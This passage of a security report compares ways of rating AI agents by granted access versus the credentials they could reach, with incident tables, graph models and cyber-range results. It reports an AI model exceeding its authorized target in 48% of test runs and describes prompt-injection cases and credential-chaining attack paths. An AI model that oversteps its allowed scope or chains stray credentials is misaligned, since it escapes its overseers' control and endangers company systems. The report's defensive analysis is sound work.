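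### What the limits cost in finished work

Narrow grants can stop an agent from completing legitimate work. Muruaga measured this on AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 949 combinations of a user's task and a planted attack. Under strict limits, the system refused every action that needed approval. In the other setting, a simulated person approved actions that lacked only an approval:

| Type of task | Completed without limits | Strict limits | Limits with simulated approval |
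|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Across all the combinations, strict limits lowered completion by 13.9 percentage points, and limits with approval lowered it by 8.6. The checks took less than a quarter of a millisecond in 99% of cases, so refusals caused almost all of the drop. The approver was simulated, so the figures leave out the time a real person would spend reading requests and the risk that a tired person would approve a bad one.

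A system can ask for approval less often if it requires approval only to expand an agent's permissions, not to reduce them. Zhang and Zhang describe an existing system, Progent, that works this way. In Muruaga's comparison on office and banking tasks, Progent and Muruaga's own system both blocked all the attacks, and Progent completed slightly more of the work. But Progent ran with manual policies in that comparison, and a company whose agents do varied work would have to keep writing new ones or let a model propose them.

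## What existing classifications of agents count as access

A company that runs an agent in a clean sandbox behind a broker can classify it by its grant, because the agent can reach nothing else. For most other agents, the grant may differ greatly from everything the agent can reach, so a rating depends on which of the two it measures. Researchers, companies and governments have published several ways to describe or rate agents. None of those below starts from the credentials an agent could find, although some would count a stray credential if an assessor knew about it.

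### Tools and human involvement

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) describes 30 widely used agent products, with 45 pieces of information about each. One is the action space, the range of actions an agent can take. The entry for Anthropic's Claude Code lists the file system, shell commands and MCP. Browser agents act by clicking, typing and moving between pages. The index is based on public documents, demonstrations and developers' corrections, not on tests of how the agents behave.

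Such an entry describes a product as its developer supplies it. It doesn't show which files are on a customer's computer or which websites the customer's browser is logged in to, and the team couldn't have learned this from public documents. The closest field covers sandboxing, which limits what an agent can inherit from its surroundings. The team found documented sandboxing or similar isolation for only 9 of the 30 products.

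The Index also rates autonomy on a five-level scale by Feng and colleagues, which names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Claude Code ranges from level 1 to level 4, depending on its settings. The scale doesn't measure access, so an agent that works alone on one spreadsheet would be at level 5, while one that asks before every change to a bank's payment system would be much lower.

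The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", which it also calls "authority". Authority in this sense depends on the tools an agent is allowed to use and its permissions on them, so it is close to what this report calls a grant. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the first version as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies deploying agents (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

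### Data, systems and reversibility

IMDA also lists factors for judging a particular use of an agent. Some affect how bad the harm could be, such as access to sensitive data, the ability to change data as well as read it, and whether someone could reverse the agent's actions. Others affect how likely the harm is, such as the agent's autonomy and its exposure to untrusted data.

These factors could cover a stray credential, but the wording is ambiguous. IMDA describes one factor as whether the agent can access sensitive data, then gives the example of an agent that *requires* customer data for its work. An assessor who relied on the example might not count a forgotten key to the customer database, even though the description covers it. IMDA's advice on the OpenClaw agent platform is clearer. It recommends giving the agent its own credentials and not installing the software on a main work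 computer that holds sensitive data.

A company can apply such factors carefully and still underrate a credential. Dayos, a software company in one of IMDA's case studies, sorts IT requests into three tiers based on how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. An agent handles the lowest tier, about 60% of requests, without an engineer. That tier includes password resets, which Dayos rates as low in severity and fully reversible. The company can issue another password, but it can't undo the disclosure if someone who wrongly received the first one has already read the account's files.

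Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test, aimed at prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions planted in something it reads. It concerns three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

Unless a person or another reliable check supervises it, an agent should have at most two of these three abilities in any session: taking in text that could be hostile, reaching something valuable, and taking actions that do damage or send data out. The worst attacks need all three, in that order.

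One of Meta's examples shows that property B can include access nobody meant to give. A research assistant that reads any website and fills in forms has A and C. It avoids B by running its browser in a sandbox "without preloaded session data", which would exclude the saved logins in a person's own browser.

The test is less useful for an agent that already has property B. Another of Meta's examples is a coding agent that can change some of a company's production systems but reads only trusted data, so it has B and C. If an administrator's key were left in its workspace, the agent would still have only B and C, so the rule would still allow it to work unsupervised. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against excessive privileges and is no substitute for least privilege.

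### The impact scope of an action

*SoK*, the survey of trust and authorization, comes closer to measuring what an agent could affect. It proposes scoring every action before the agent takes it. The risk of an action is the largest of three scores:

$$R = \max(r_{\text{conf}},\, r_{\text{rev}},\, r_{\text{scope}})$$

The first score reflects how confidential the data is, and the second reflects how hard the action would be to undo. The third, impact scope, reflects how far the effects could spread, and is low for an action confined to one user's session and high for one that could change settings across a whole company. The system divides its trust in the agent's information and plan by $R$, and lets the action go ahead automatically only if the result is above a threshold.

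In one of the survey's examples, an advertisement contains a hidden instruction for a phone agent to transfer money. The trust score is 0.027, largely because the instruction came from a web page, and the risk is 1, so the system asks the user to confirm. The threshold in this example is 1.5 and trust scores can't exceed 1, so an action with a risk of 1 could never pass the threshold, even if the user had requested it.

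Because the method takes the largest score as the overall risk, adding a credential to a file may not change the result. Suppose a file scores 0.9 for confidentiality because it contains personal data. If someone adds an administrator's token to it, the scope score for reading the file might rise from 0.1 to 0.9, but the overall risk would stay at 0.9. The method also rates actions one at a time, so a company that wanted to classify whole agents would have to decide which actions to include.

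### Direct and effective blast radius

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, rates whole agents by how widely their permitted actions are spread across a company. The company's systems form a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, its divisions at depth 1, and smaller units below them. For actions at two different places in the tree, the distance is

$$d = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

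where $D$ is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both places. $F$ is a number from 1 to 2 that depends on the more sensitive of the two. An agent that can act in two divisions therefore has a much larger radius than one whose actions all fall within a single team.

The direct blast radius is the greatest distance between any two actions the company has assigned to the agent. The effective blast radius also counts the actions of other agents that the agent can influence by writing something they read or exchanging messages with them. The company chooses how large a potential influence must be to count.

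In Parisel's example, one agent can write to a financial data feed and to a queue, which gives it a direct radius of about 0.05. An engineering agent reads the queue and can also read a key for signing software, which raises the first agent's effective radius to about 0.22. Three of the ten agents have a larger effective radius than direct radius. Two exceed Parisel's limit of 0.5, but both do so through actions assigned to them directly. A separate check detects problems that the radius does not reflect, such as an agent that can influence the agent approving its requests.

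Of these measures, the effective radius is the most like a reachable closure, but it follows influence between agents and leaves out credentials, which often give access in the opposite direction. Suppose a deployment agent saves its token in a file that a coding agent reads. In Parisel's graph, the deployment agent can influence the coding agent because it writes what the other reads, so the coding agent's actions may count towards the deployment agent's radius. But the coding agent gains access from the token, and the graph doesn't show this unless the coding agent can also write to or message the deployment agent.

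The radius also does not measure what an agent does in each place. Parisel notes that reading a resource and deleting it are at distance zero from each other, so switching an agent's access from reading to deleting does not change its radius.

### One agent in two workspaces

Suppose a company publishes a free software library and uses an agent to fix its bugs. The agent reads bug reports that anyone can submit, edits a copy of the code, runs tests in a shell and posts proposed fixes on the library's public page. A person approves each fix before it goes into the library. The agent's only credential covers that one project, and its workspace holds nothing private.

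A second workspace has the same agent, instructions and task, but a colleague has left an administrator's token for the company's cloud account in a settings file. The token works from that workspace, and anyone who has it can read, change or delete the customer database.

| Measure | Clean workspace | Workspace with the token | Does the rating change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action space in the Index | Files, shell commands and posting fixes | The same | No |
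| Autonomy level | 4, with the user as approver | The same | No |
| Singapore's action space | The allowed tools and their permissions | The same | No |
| Singapore's risk factors | No sensitive data, and fixes are easy to reverse | Sensitive data, and deletion may be permanent | Only if the assessor counts access the task doesn't require |
| Rule of Two | A and C, so it may work alone | A, B and C, so it needs supervision | Yes, if the assessor knows about the token |
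| Impact scope | Low for the agent's usual actions | Low for those actions, but high for deleting the database | Only when the agent tries to use the token |
| Direct and effective blast radius | 0.03 | 0.03, or 1 if the company lists the token's permissions as the agent's | Only if someone lists them |

The blast radius figures assume that the code, test results and public page belong to one team at depth 2 and aren't sensitive, which gives $1 \times 2^{-5} \approx 0.03$. The customer database belongs to another division and has the highest sensitivity, so its distance from the code is $2 \times 2^{-1} = 1$, the largest value the formula allows. No other agent reads the proposed fixes, so the direct and effective figures are equal.

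The Rule of Two gives the clearest warning, partly because the agent started with no sensitive access. If the agent had already been able to read one customer's address, the rule would have required supervision before the token appeared, and the token would not have changed that requirement.

The autonomy level stays the same but becomes misleading, because the person approves changes to the library while the agent can send requests to the cloud account without anyone's approval.

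An assessor who found the token would presumably delete it, and the agent would go back to its first rating. Counting known stray credentials may therefore be useful mainly because it makes people look for them. A rating that covered undiscovered ones would need an estimate or a cautious assumption, such as that every unchecked workspace contains an administrator's token.

### The case for counting only the grant

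An agent's grant is easier to audit than its closure, which is everything the agent can reach. IMDA recommends that companies issue every agent's identity from a central system that also tracks its permissions, and an auditor can compare those records with what managers approved. Different people can also agree on what a product's documents say. In the Index, a second person reviewed every entry, and the team had to settle disagreements in only 37 of 1,350 fields. To audit a closure, someone would have to search every place the agent can read, then find out what each credential there gives access to.

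A rating based on what an agent was granted also stays the same when a colleague saves a key in the wrong place, so a buyer can put the rating in a contract and a regulator can attach duties to it.

The grant also shows who is responsible. IMDA advises companies to link each agent to a person or department and record who delegated what to it. If the agent then deletes a database, the company can check the record to see whether anyone had allowed it to. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions are authorized. If the cloud token is listed as part of the agent's access, a reader might assume the agent is allowed to use it.

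Finally, a developer can describe its product but not what is on every customer's computer. For agents that businesses build on a vendor's platform, Staufer and colleagues write that neither the vendor nor the business fully controls or can see the other's contribution. A product rating that included stray credentials would penalize the vendor for a token one customer had forgotten about and wouldn't help other customers choose between products.

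### Two installations with the same rating

The two bug-fixing agents get the same rating if they are rated by what they were granted, although only one can delete the customer database. This matters if a company uses ratings to decide how closely to check each agent. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, sorts agents into five levels of agency. Lower levels get a quick review, while higher ones require an architecture review and, where appropriate, testing. MSD considers the scope of an agent's permissions and data, but an assessor who took these from the declared set-up would send both bug-fixing agents through the same review, and if it were the quick one, reviewers might not open the settings file.

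For some agents, a list of tools describes the grant poorly. An agent whose only tool looks up the status of an order can do little else, wherever it runs. But an agent that can run shell commands can do anything the shell's account can do on that machine, and the rating leaves out both the account and the machine. IMDA makes a similar point about agents that operate a computer and browser, which can take any action a person could take with them. Ratings of these agents are stable partly because they omit what varies most between installations.

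The records of responsibility are incomplete for the same reason. They show who asked the agent to fix bugs, but not who left the token or who should have revoked it. IMDA also advises that people shouldn't give an agent more access than they have themselves. Every permission in the agent's record for the second workspace follows that rule, yet the agent can do far more there than a developer who has no cloud access.

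A company could keep the grant as the description of the product and add a record for each installation. That record would list the account the agent runs under, the credentials a scan found, what they open, and the date of the scan. It could be short where a ceiling limits every route the agent might use. These records would distinguish the two bug-fixing agents, because the second agent's record would either list an administrator's token or show that nobody had looked for one. They would not settle whether a class based on the full closure could tell agents apart.

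## Whether reachable authority tells agents apart

A rating based on everything an agent can reach is useful only if it differs from one agent to the next. Seven incidents and the invented person with eight online accounts give a first idea of how far chains of credentials go:

| Case | First credential | Hops | Kind of link | Would policy analysis have shown it? | What would have cut it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
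| PocketOS | Account token in an unrelated file | 1 | Stored secret | No | Running the agent under an account that can't read the file |
| METR | API key that the agent revealed to a stranger | 1 | Stored secret, released by a confused deputy | No | Keeping the key out of the model's reach |
| Salesloft Drift | Unidentified, perhaps a secret in Salesloft's code | 2, with a third attempted | Stored secrets and OAuth grants | The grants, but not the keys in support cases | Accepting Drift's tokens only from Drift's own network addresses |
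| Vercel | An employee's OAuth token, held by Context AI | At least 2 | OAuth grant, then unexplained | Only the broad grant | Stopping employees from making such grants |
| Uber (partly the intruder's claim) | Contractor's password | 2 | Stored secret, then policy | The vault administrator's rights, but not the password in the script | Giving the script a weaker vault account |
| Notebook server | AWS keys left on the server | 3 | Stored secret, policy, stored secret | Yes, for the middle link | Removing the keys' permission to read the SSH key |
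| Capital One | Role keys supplied by the cloud | 1 | Policy | Yes | Removing the role's access to the application files |
| Inbox (invented) | Inbox access, given on purpose | 2 | Credentials sent on request | No | Giving the agent no web browser |

In every case, the credentials worked, and no chain needed more than three hops. Policy analysis would have shown the most important link at Capital One and on the notebook server, where an access rule was too broad. In the other cases, an essential link was in a file, a script, an email or another company's systems.

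The known access was limited to a single hosting company at PocketOS and a single cloud account at Capital One. But a closure would also include routes that nobody tried.

### The collapse objection

An agent with a shell, a network connection and unlimited hops may be able to reach everything. If every agent can reach everything, they all have the same closure, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

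The definition itself pushes in this direction. A system belongs to the closure if even one chain leads to it, however long or unlikely. A credential saved anywhere in the company can make the closure larger, but never smaller. And if agent $a$ can obtain credential $h$, it gains everything that $h$ leads to:

$$h \in C^*(a) \;\Rightarrow\; C^*(h) \subseteq C^*(a)$$

Most companies have a few credentials that give access, directly or indirectly, to almost every system, such as a vault administrator's password. Two agents that can both obtain that password have nearly the same closure, even if one looks up opening hours and the other runs the payroll.

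An analyst who wants a safe bound makes the problem worse by counting every uncertain route as open, which moves more agents into the top class. The company ends up rating every agent as able to reach everything, which may be true but doesn't help anyone decide which agent to watch. A rating based on what each agent was granted would at least distinguish the payroll agent from the one that looks up opening hours.

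### A random network

Whether this happens depends on how densely credentials connect a company's systems. Suppose an agent starts at one of $n$ places, such as an account or a machine, and each place gives access to an average of $c$ others, chosen at random.

If $c$ is below 1, each hop adds fewer places than the one before. The average closure, including the starting place, is

$$1 + c + c^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-c}$$

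At $c = 0.8$ this is five places, whether the company has a thousand or a million.

If $c$ is above 1, some starting points lead to a large part of the network. Let $S$ be the share of starting points that do. A starting point has a small closure only if none of its links leads to a place with a large one. In a large random network, the probability of this is $e^{-cS}$, so

$$S = 1 - e^{-cS}$$

Reversing every link gives a random network of the same kind, so $S$ is also the share of the network that each of these starting points reaches. *Directed cycles and related structures in random graphs* adds that a share $S^2$ of all places forms a core where every place can reach every other.

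An analyst who sorts agents into "small closure" and "large closure" would put two randomly chosen agents in different classes with probability $2S(1-S)$:

| Links per place, $c$ | Starting points with a large closure | Share of the network that each reaches | Chance that two agents get different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | None | Five places on average | 0% |
| 1.2 | 31% | 31% | 43% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 32% |
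| 3 | 94% | 94% | 11% |

The objection is nearly right at $c = 3$ but wrong at $c = 1.2$. Even at $c = 2$, a fifth of the network is out of reach for almost every agent. At $c = 0.8$, every agent is in the lower class, but the closures are short enough for a person to read and compare.

The average closure grows abruptly near $c = 1$. In a network of 100,000 places, raising $c$ from 0.8 to 1.2 increases it from 5 places to about 9,800. A company could therefore go from safe to exposed through decisions that all looked minor. Closures may also be harder to compute near $c = 1$. *The critical window in random digraphs* (2019) notes that a linear-time method exists when $c$ is clearly below or above 1, but leaves open whether one exists in between.

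### How real networks differ

Nobody has published a value of $c$ for the places where agents run. GitGuardian found about one working secret for every two infected machines. If each secret opened one further machine of the same kind, the average closure would be about two machines. But one secret may open hundreds of systems, or none that hold further credentials, and access rules add links that a search for secrets doesn't find.

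Real links are also unevenly distributed, so closures can grow quickly even when the average number of links per place is low. Suppose 10 of 1,000 places each have 40 links in and 40 links out, while the rest average only 0.1 in each direction. The overall average is about 0.5 in each direction, but most links lead to one of the ten busy places, so the place a link leads to has about 32 outgoing links on average.

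Differences in the number of links can also help to tell agents apart. *Random graphs as models of networks* calculates how a place's chance of belonging to the core depends on its number of links. If each outgoing link has a probability $u$ of not leading to the core, an agent with $j$ links can reach the core with probability $1 - u^j$. With $u = 0.8$, this is 20% for an agent with one link and 89% for an agent with ten. Removing credentials from an agent's own surroundings therefore lowers its chance of reaching the core, even if nothing else in the company changes.

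Administrators also arrange links on purpose. Many companies manage Windows accounts and machines with Microsoft's Active Directory, and recommended practice divides these into tiers. Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, explains that links should run only downward, from more privileged tiers to less privileged ones. If everyone follows this rule, an agent at the bottom can't reach the top, however many links there are. But an administrator who signs in to an ordinary computer creates a link upward, because whoever controls that computer can act as the administrator.

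*Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) points out that an organization can't remove every link, because it needs some of this access for its normal operations. It also finds that these networks have a special structure that makes it easier to calculate which links to remove.

### Measurements on identity graphs

The most detailed measurement is from Heat-ray, the 2009 study of "identity snowball" attacks. Dunagan and colleagues used eight and a half days of data from March 2007 to map 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups at one large organization. The map had about 4.5 million links, each meaning that control of one item could give control of another. For example, someone who controlled a machine could take over every account that logged in there, and someone who controlled an account could take over every machine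 it administered.

The team picked 1,000 machines at random from those where someone had logged in. From 981 of them, an intruder could reach more than 1,000 other machines. Unlike breach reports, this sample isn't limited to cases where something went wrong, so it is strong evidence that closures in a real organization can be very large.

It is weaker evidence that they were all the same. For confidentiality, the team didn't report exact counts above 1,000. That is only about 0.5% of the machines, so two machines with counts above 1,000 could have had very different closures.

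The calculation also assumed that people would keep logging in to the same machines. Assuming instead that no one ever logged in again, an intruder starting from a typical machine could still reach over 700 others within a day and over 1,000 within four days.

Heat-ray then proposed links to remove. The team judged the proposals by guidelines based on its work with administrators, and recalculated how far an intruder could get:

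| State of the network | Machines, out of 1,000, that led to over 1,000 others | Chance that two machines get different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 981 | 4% |
| After one round of changes | 453 | 50% |
| After ten rounds | 41 | 8% |

According to the paper, the first round made only 78 changes. Nine removed administrative rights from oversized groups, and 69 stopped automated scripts from exposing powerful accounts. The classes were uninformative at the start because nearly every machine was dangerous. After ten rounds, most machines were again in the same class, but the rating was now useful because it identified the 4% that needed close attention.

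Simpler rules worked less well, so the choice of which links to remove matters more than the number removed. Taking administrative rights from 167 groups left at least 503 dangerous starting points, restricting powerful accounts to one machine each left at least 776, and using both rules left at least 240.

Newer figures support the same conclusion but are less detailed. Ngo, citing a 2025 work by Atkinson, reports that about 70% of users in the surveyed Active Directory networks had at least one path to the most privileged tier. Ngo also cites a survey in which hired testers took full control of up to 82% of the networks they assessed. Testers can use any method, including software flaws, so the 82% doesn't measure credentials alone.

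SpecterOps' *2025 State of Attack Path Management* (2025) describes how much such results depend on the map. The company's BloodHound software, which maps who could take over which account, grew from three kinds of item and a few kinds of link in 2016 to over 30 kinds of item and more than 130 kinds of link by 2025. When SpecterOps added links between companies' own directories and their Microsoft cloud accounts, some networks that had shown no path to the top administrator showed many, although the networks themselves had not changed. Closures measured with different versions of a tool are therefore hard to compare.

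SpecterOps also warns that more AI agents will mean more identities and more attack paths. It shows that a fully connected group of 3 places has 6 paths that visit all of them, while a group of 10 has more than 3.6 million. But the number of paths doesn't measure reach, because an agent in the larger group still reaches only 10 places. Extra agents enlarge closures only if they bring enough new links.

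An agent's permissions can also change over time. In *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, Parisel (2026) studied the accounts that programs use in a large Microsoft cloud environment and found persistent patterns of escalation that a single snapshot didn't reveal. Two agents with the same permissions today may therefore deserve different ratings if one regularly gains more.

These measurements support the collapse objection only as a description of neglected networks, because Heat-ray's calculated changes removed most of the large closures. SpecterOps, which sells the software its customers used, reports that they often cut their exposure at the highest tier by over 30% in the first month, and that one had eliminated every path to that tier after six months.

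### Three agents with almost the same closure

A company whose network has already collapsed can still try to separate its agents by changing what it counts. Suppose it has a support agent, a testing agent and a sales agent, each with a shell. Because of an old group membership, all three run under accounts that administer 240 test machines. Two also have a route to the customer database:

- The testing agent can find a storage key, which leads to a deployment token. The token lets it request the database password, which a person has to approve. That makes three hops.
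- The sales agent can exploit a flaw in an internal server to get a backup key. The backup contains the database password, so this route takes two hops.

A cautious analyst assumes that the person will approve the request and that the flaw will work. The full closures then contain 240, 241 and 241 systems, and all three agents get the same class. Other ways of counting give different results:

| What the company counts | Support agent | Testing agent | Sales agent |
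|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in the full closure | 240 | 241 | 241 |
| Database within two hops | No | No | Yes |
| Estimated chance of reaching the database | 0% | 40.5% | 4.5% |
| Critical systems, if only the database is listed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Database, relying on the approver to refuse | No | No | Yes |
| Database, for a model that can't exploit the flaw | No | Yes | No |
| Database, for a model that can | No | Yes | Yes |

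The support agent is never rated the most dangerous, but which of the other two is depends on the rating method.

### Limiting hops and weighting links

The simplest fix is to stop the calculation after a fixed number of rounds. In the random network with $c = 2$, an agent limited to three hops reaches about $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15$ places. Without the limit, it would probably reach 80% of the network.

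Any limit on the number of hops is somewhat arbitrary. A limit of three would cover every chain in the opening table, but a limit of one would have missed Uber's vault. Hops also aren't necessarily an obstacle. Once the intruder on the notebook server began using the AWS keys, the rest of the chain took less than six minutes. The rating also goes out of date as soon as somebody copies a key to a more convenient place. If a colleague saves the deployment token next to the storage key, the testing agent needs only two hops.

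Weighting links by difficulty corrects the odd result that the sales agent looks more dangerous because its route is shorter. Suppose the analyst gives each ordinary step a 90% chance of success, the approval 50% and the flaw 5%. Then

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.405 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.045$$

A program can find the easiest chain in a large network by giving each link the length $-\ln p$ and searching for the shortest route.

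These numbers are only as accurate as the analyst's guesses. If the sales agent can try to exploit the flaw 20 times, and each attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding at least once rises from 5% to 64%. Its chance of reaching the database then rises from 4.5% to about 58%, which is higher than the testing agent's.

Heat-ray learned its millions of weights from decisions about which links to keep or cut, so nobody had to set them by hand. But those weights measured how disruptive it would be to remove a link, not how hard it would be for an intruder to use it. Even as a measure of disruption, they didn't match the recorded decisions for about a fifth of the links that Dunagan and colleagues had held back for testing. To learn how hard links are to use, a company would need records of intruders' failed and successful attempts, and few companies have many of either.

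### Counting only critical systems

A company can also ignore the 240 test machines and count only the systems on a list, such as the customer database. This separates the support agent from the other two and gives a rating that a manager can understand. SpecterOps recommends including not just the highest administrative accounts but whatever the business depends on, such as regulated data or a hospital's MRI machine.

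The people who run each part of the business have to write the list, and they may disagree about what is critical. Dunagan and colleagues rejected this approach for large organizations, arguing that losing a large number of "low-value" desktops would also be unacceptable. The support agent scores zero on the list, yet it could wipe 240 machines and stop testing for weeks. The list also goes out of date when data moves. If a developer copies customer records onto a test machine to investigate a bug, all three agents can read them, but the rating doesn't change until someone adds that machine to the list.

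### Relying on known behaviour

An analyst who trusts the approver to refuse the testing agent's request can remove the database from that agent's closure. This bound is partly behavioural, and Miller and Shapiro argue that leaving out such bounds also leads to errors. Earlier researchers treated every program as hostile, so they ignored programs whose job is to enforce limits and wrongly "proved" that capability systems couldn't enforce some basic policies. The collapse objection may involve a similar mistake if its conclusion that an agent can reach everything depends on ignoring the programs that would stop the agent.

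Someone has to check that behaviour again after every change, which is harder for a person who approves requests than for a short program.

Good behaviour in tests doesn't guarantee that a model will stay within its scope. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but if a model behaves well in 100 independent runs, for example, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. The result is also weak evidence of how the model would behave if somebody instructed it to attack, as any visitor could have done with METR's agent.

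### Counting what a given model can exploit

The original definition of the reachable closure assumes that systems enforce their own rules. The flaw on the sales agent's route breaks that assumption, so an analyst has to decide whether to include it. One option is to define the closure for a particular model $M$ by replacing $R(X)$ in the original calculation with $R_M(X)$, the credentials that $M$ can obtain once it has $X$, including by exploiting flaws.

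A more capable model has the same closure or a larger one. For example, the sales agent can reach the database only if its model can exploit the flaw.

Public tests suggest how quickly this answer can change. Some use a cyber range, a simulated network in which testers measure whether a model can carry out an attack. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports results from the institute's hardest range, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two models on the company's own tests. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* covers an easier range called The Last Ones.

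| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol: no successful attempt | GPT-6 Astra: every completed run |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27% | GPT-6 Astra: 59% |
| FrontierCyber, hard challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol: 17% | GPT-6 Astra: 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol: none | GPT-6 Astra: none |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts | A newer version of it: 6 of 10 |

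GPT-6.2 Astra also solved Zero Energy in every completed run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models started with access to the network but no credentials for its accounts. A closure computed only from credentials and permissions would have been almost empty, yet the models gained administrative control of the research systems.

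This doesn't mean that every agent running on these models can reach everything in its company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. The range was small and lacked the cloud services that company networks usually include, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Neither of Irregular's models solved any elite challenges, so some obstacles still limit what a model can reach.

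A score for a whole range also doesn't show whether a model could exploit the flaw on the sales agent's route. An average success rate of 59% may combine tasks the model always completes with tasks it never does. To find out, the company would have to test the model on a copy of its own network. At a few hundred dollars per run, repeating the test for each new model might be affordable, although building a realistic copy would cost much more. A model's failure would be weak evidence of safety, because a company that had removed links that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't exploit might have had to restore them for GPT-6 Astra.

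Capability-based ratings can therefore go out of date within months, even if the network doesn't change. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months. Even if a company chooses a weaker model for its agent, an intruder who takes over the agent's machine can soon bring a stronger one. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the centre considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

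Ordinary credentials still matter. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, in most cases by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials.

A company could therefore keep two records for each agent, one of the critical systems it can reach with working credentials alone and one of those it can reach only by exploiting a flaw. The database would appear in the testing agent's credential record, in the sales agent's flaw record, and in neither record for the support agent. The credential record would need updating when keys or permissions change, and the flaw record would also need a new test whenever a stronger model appears.
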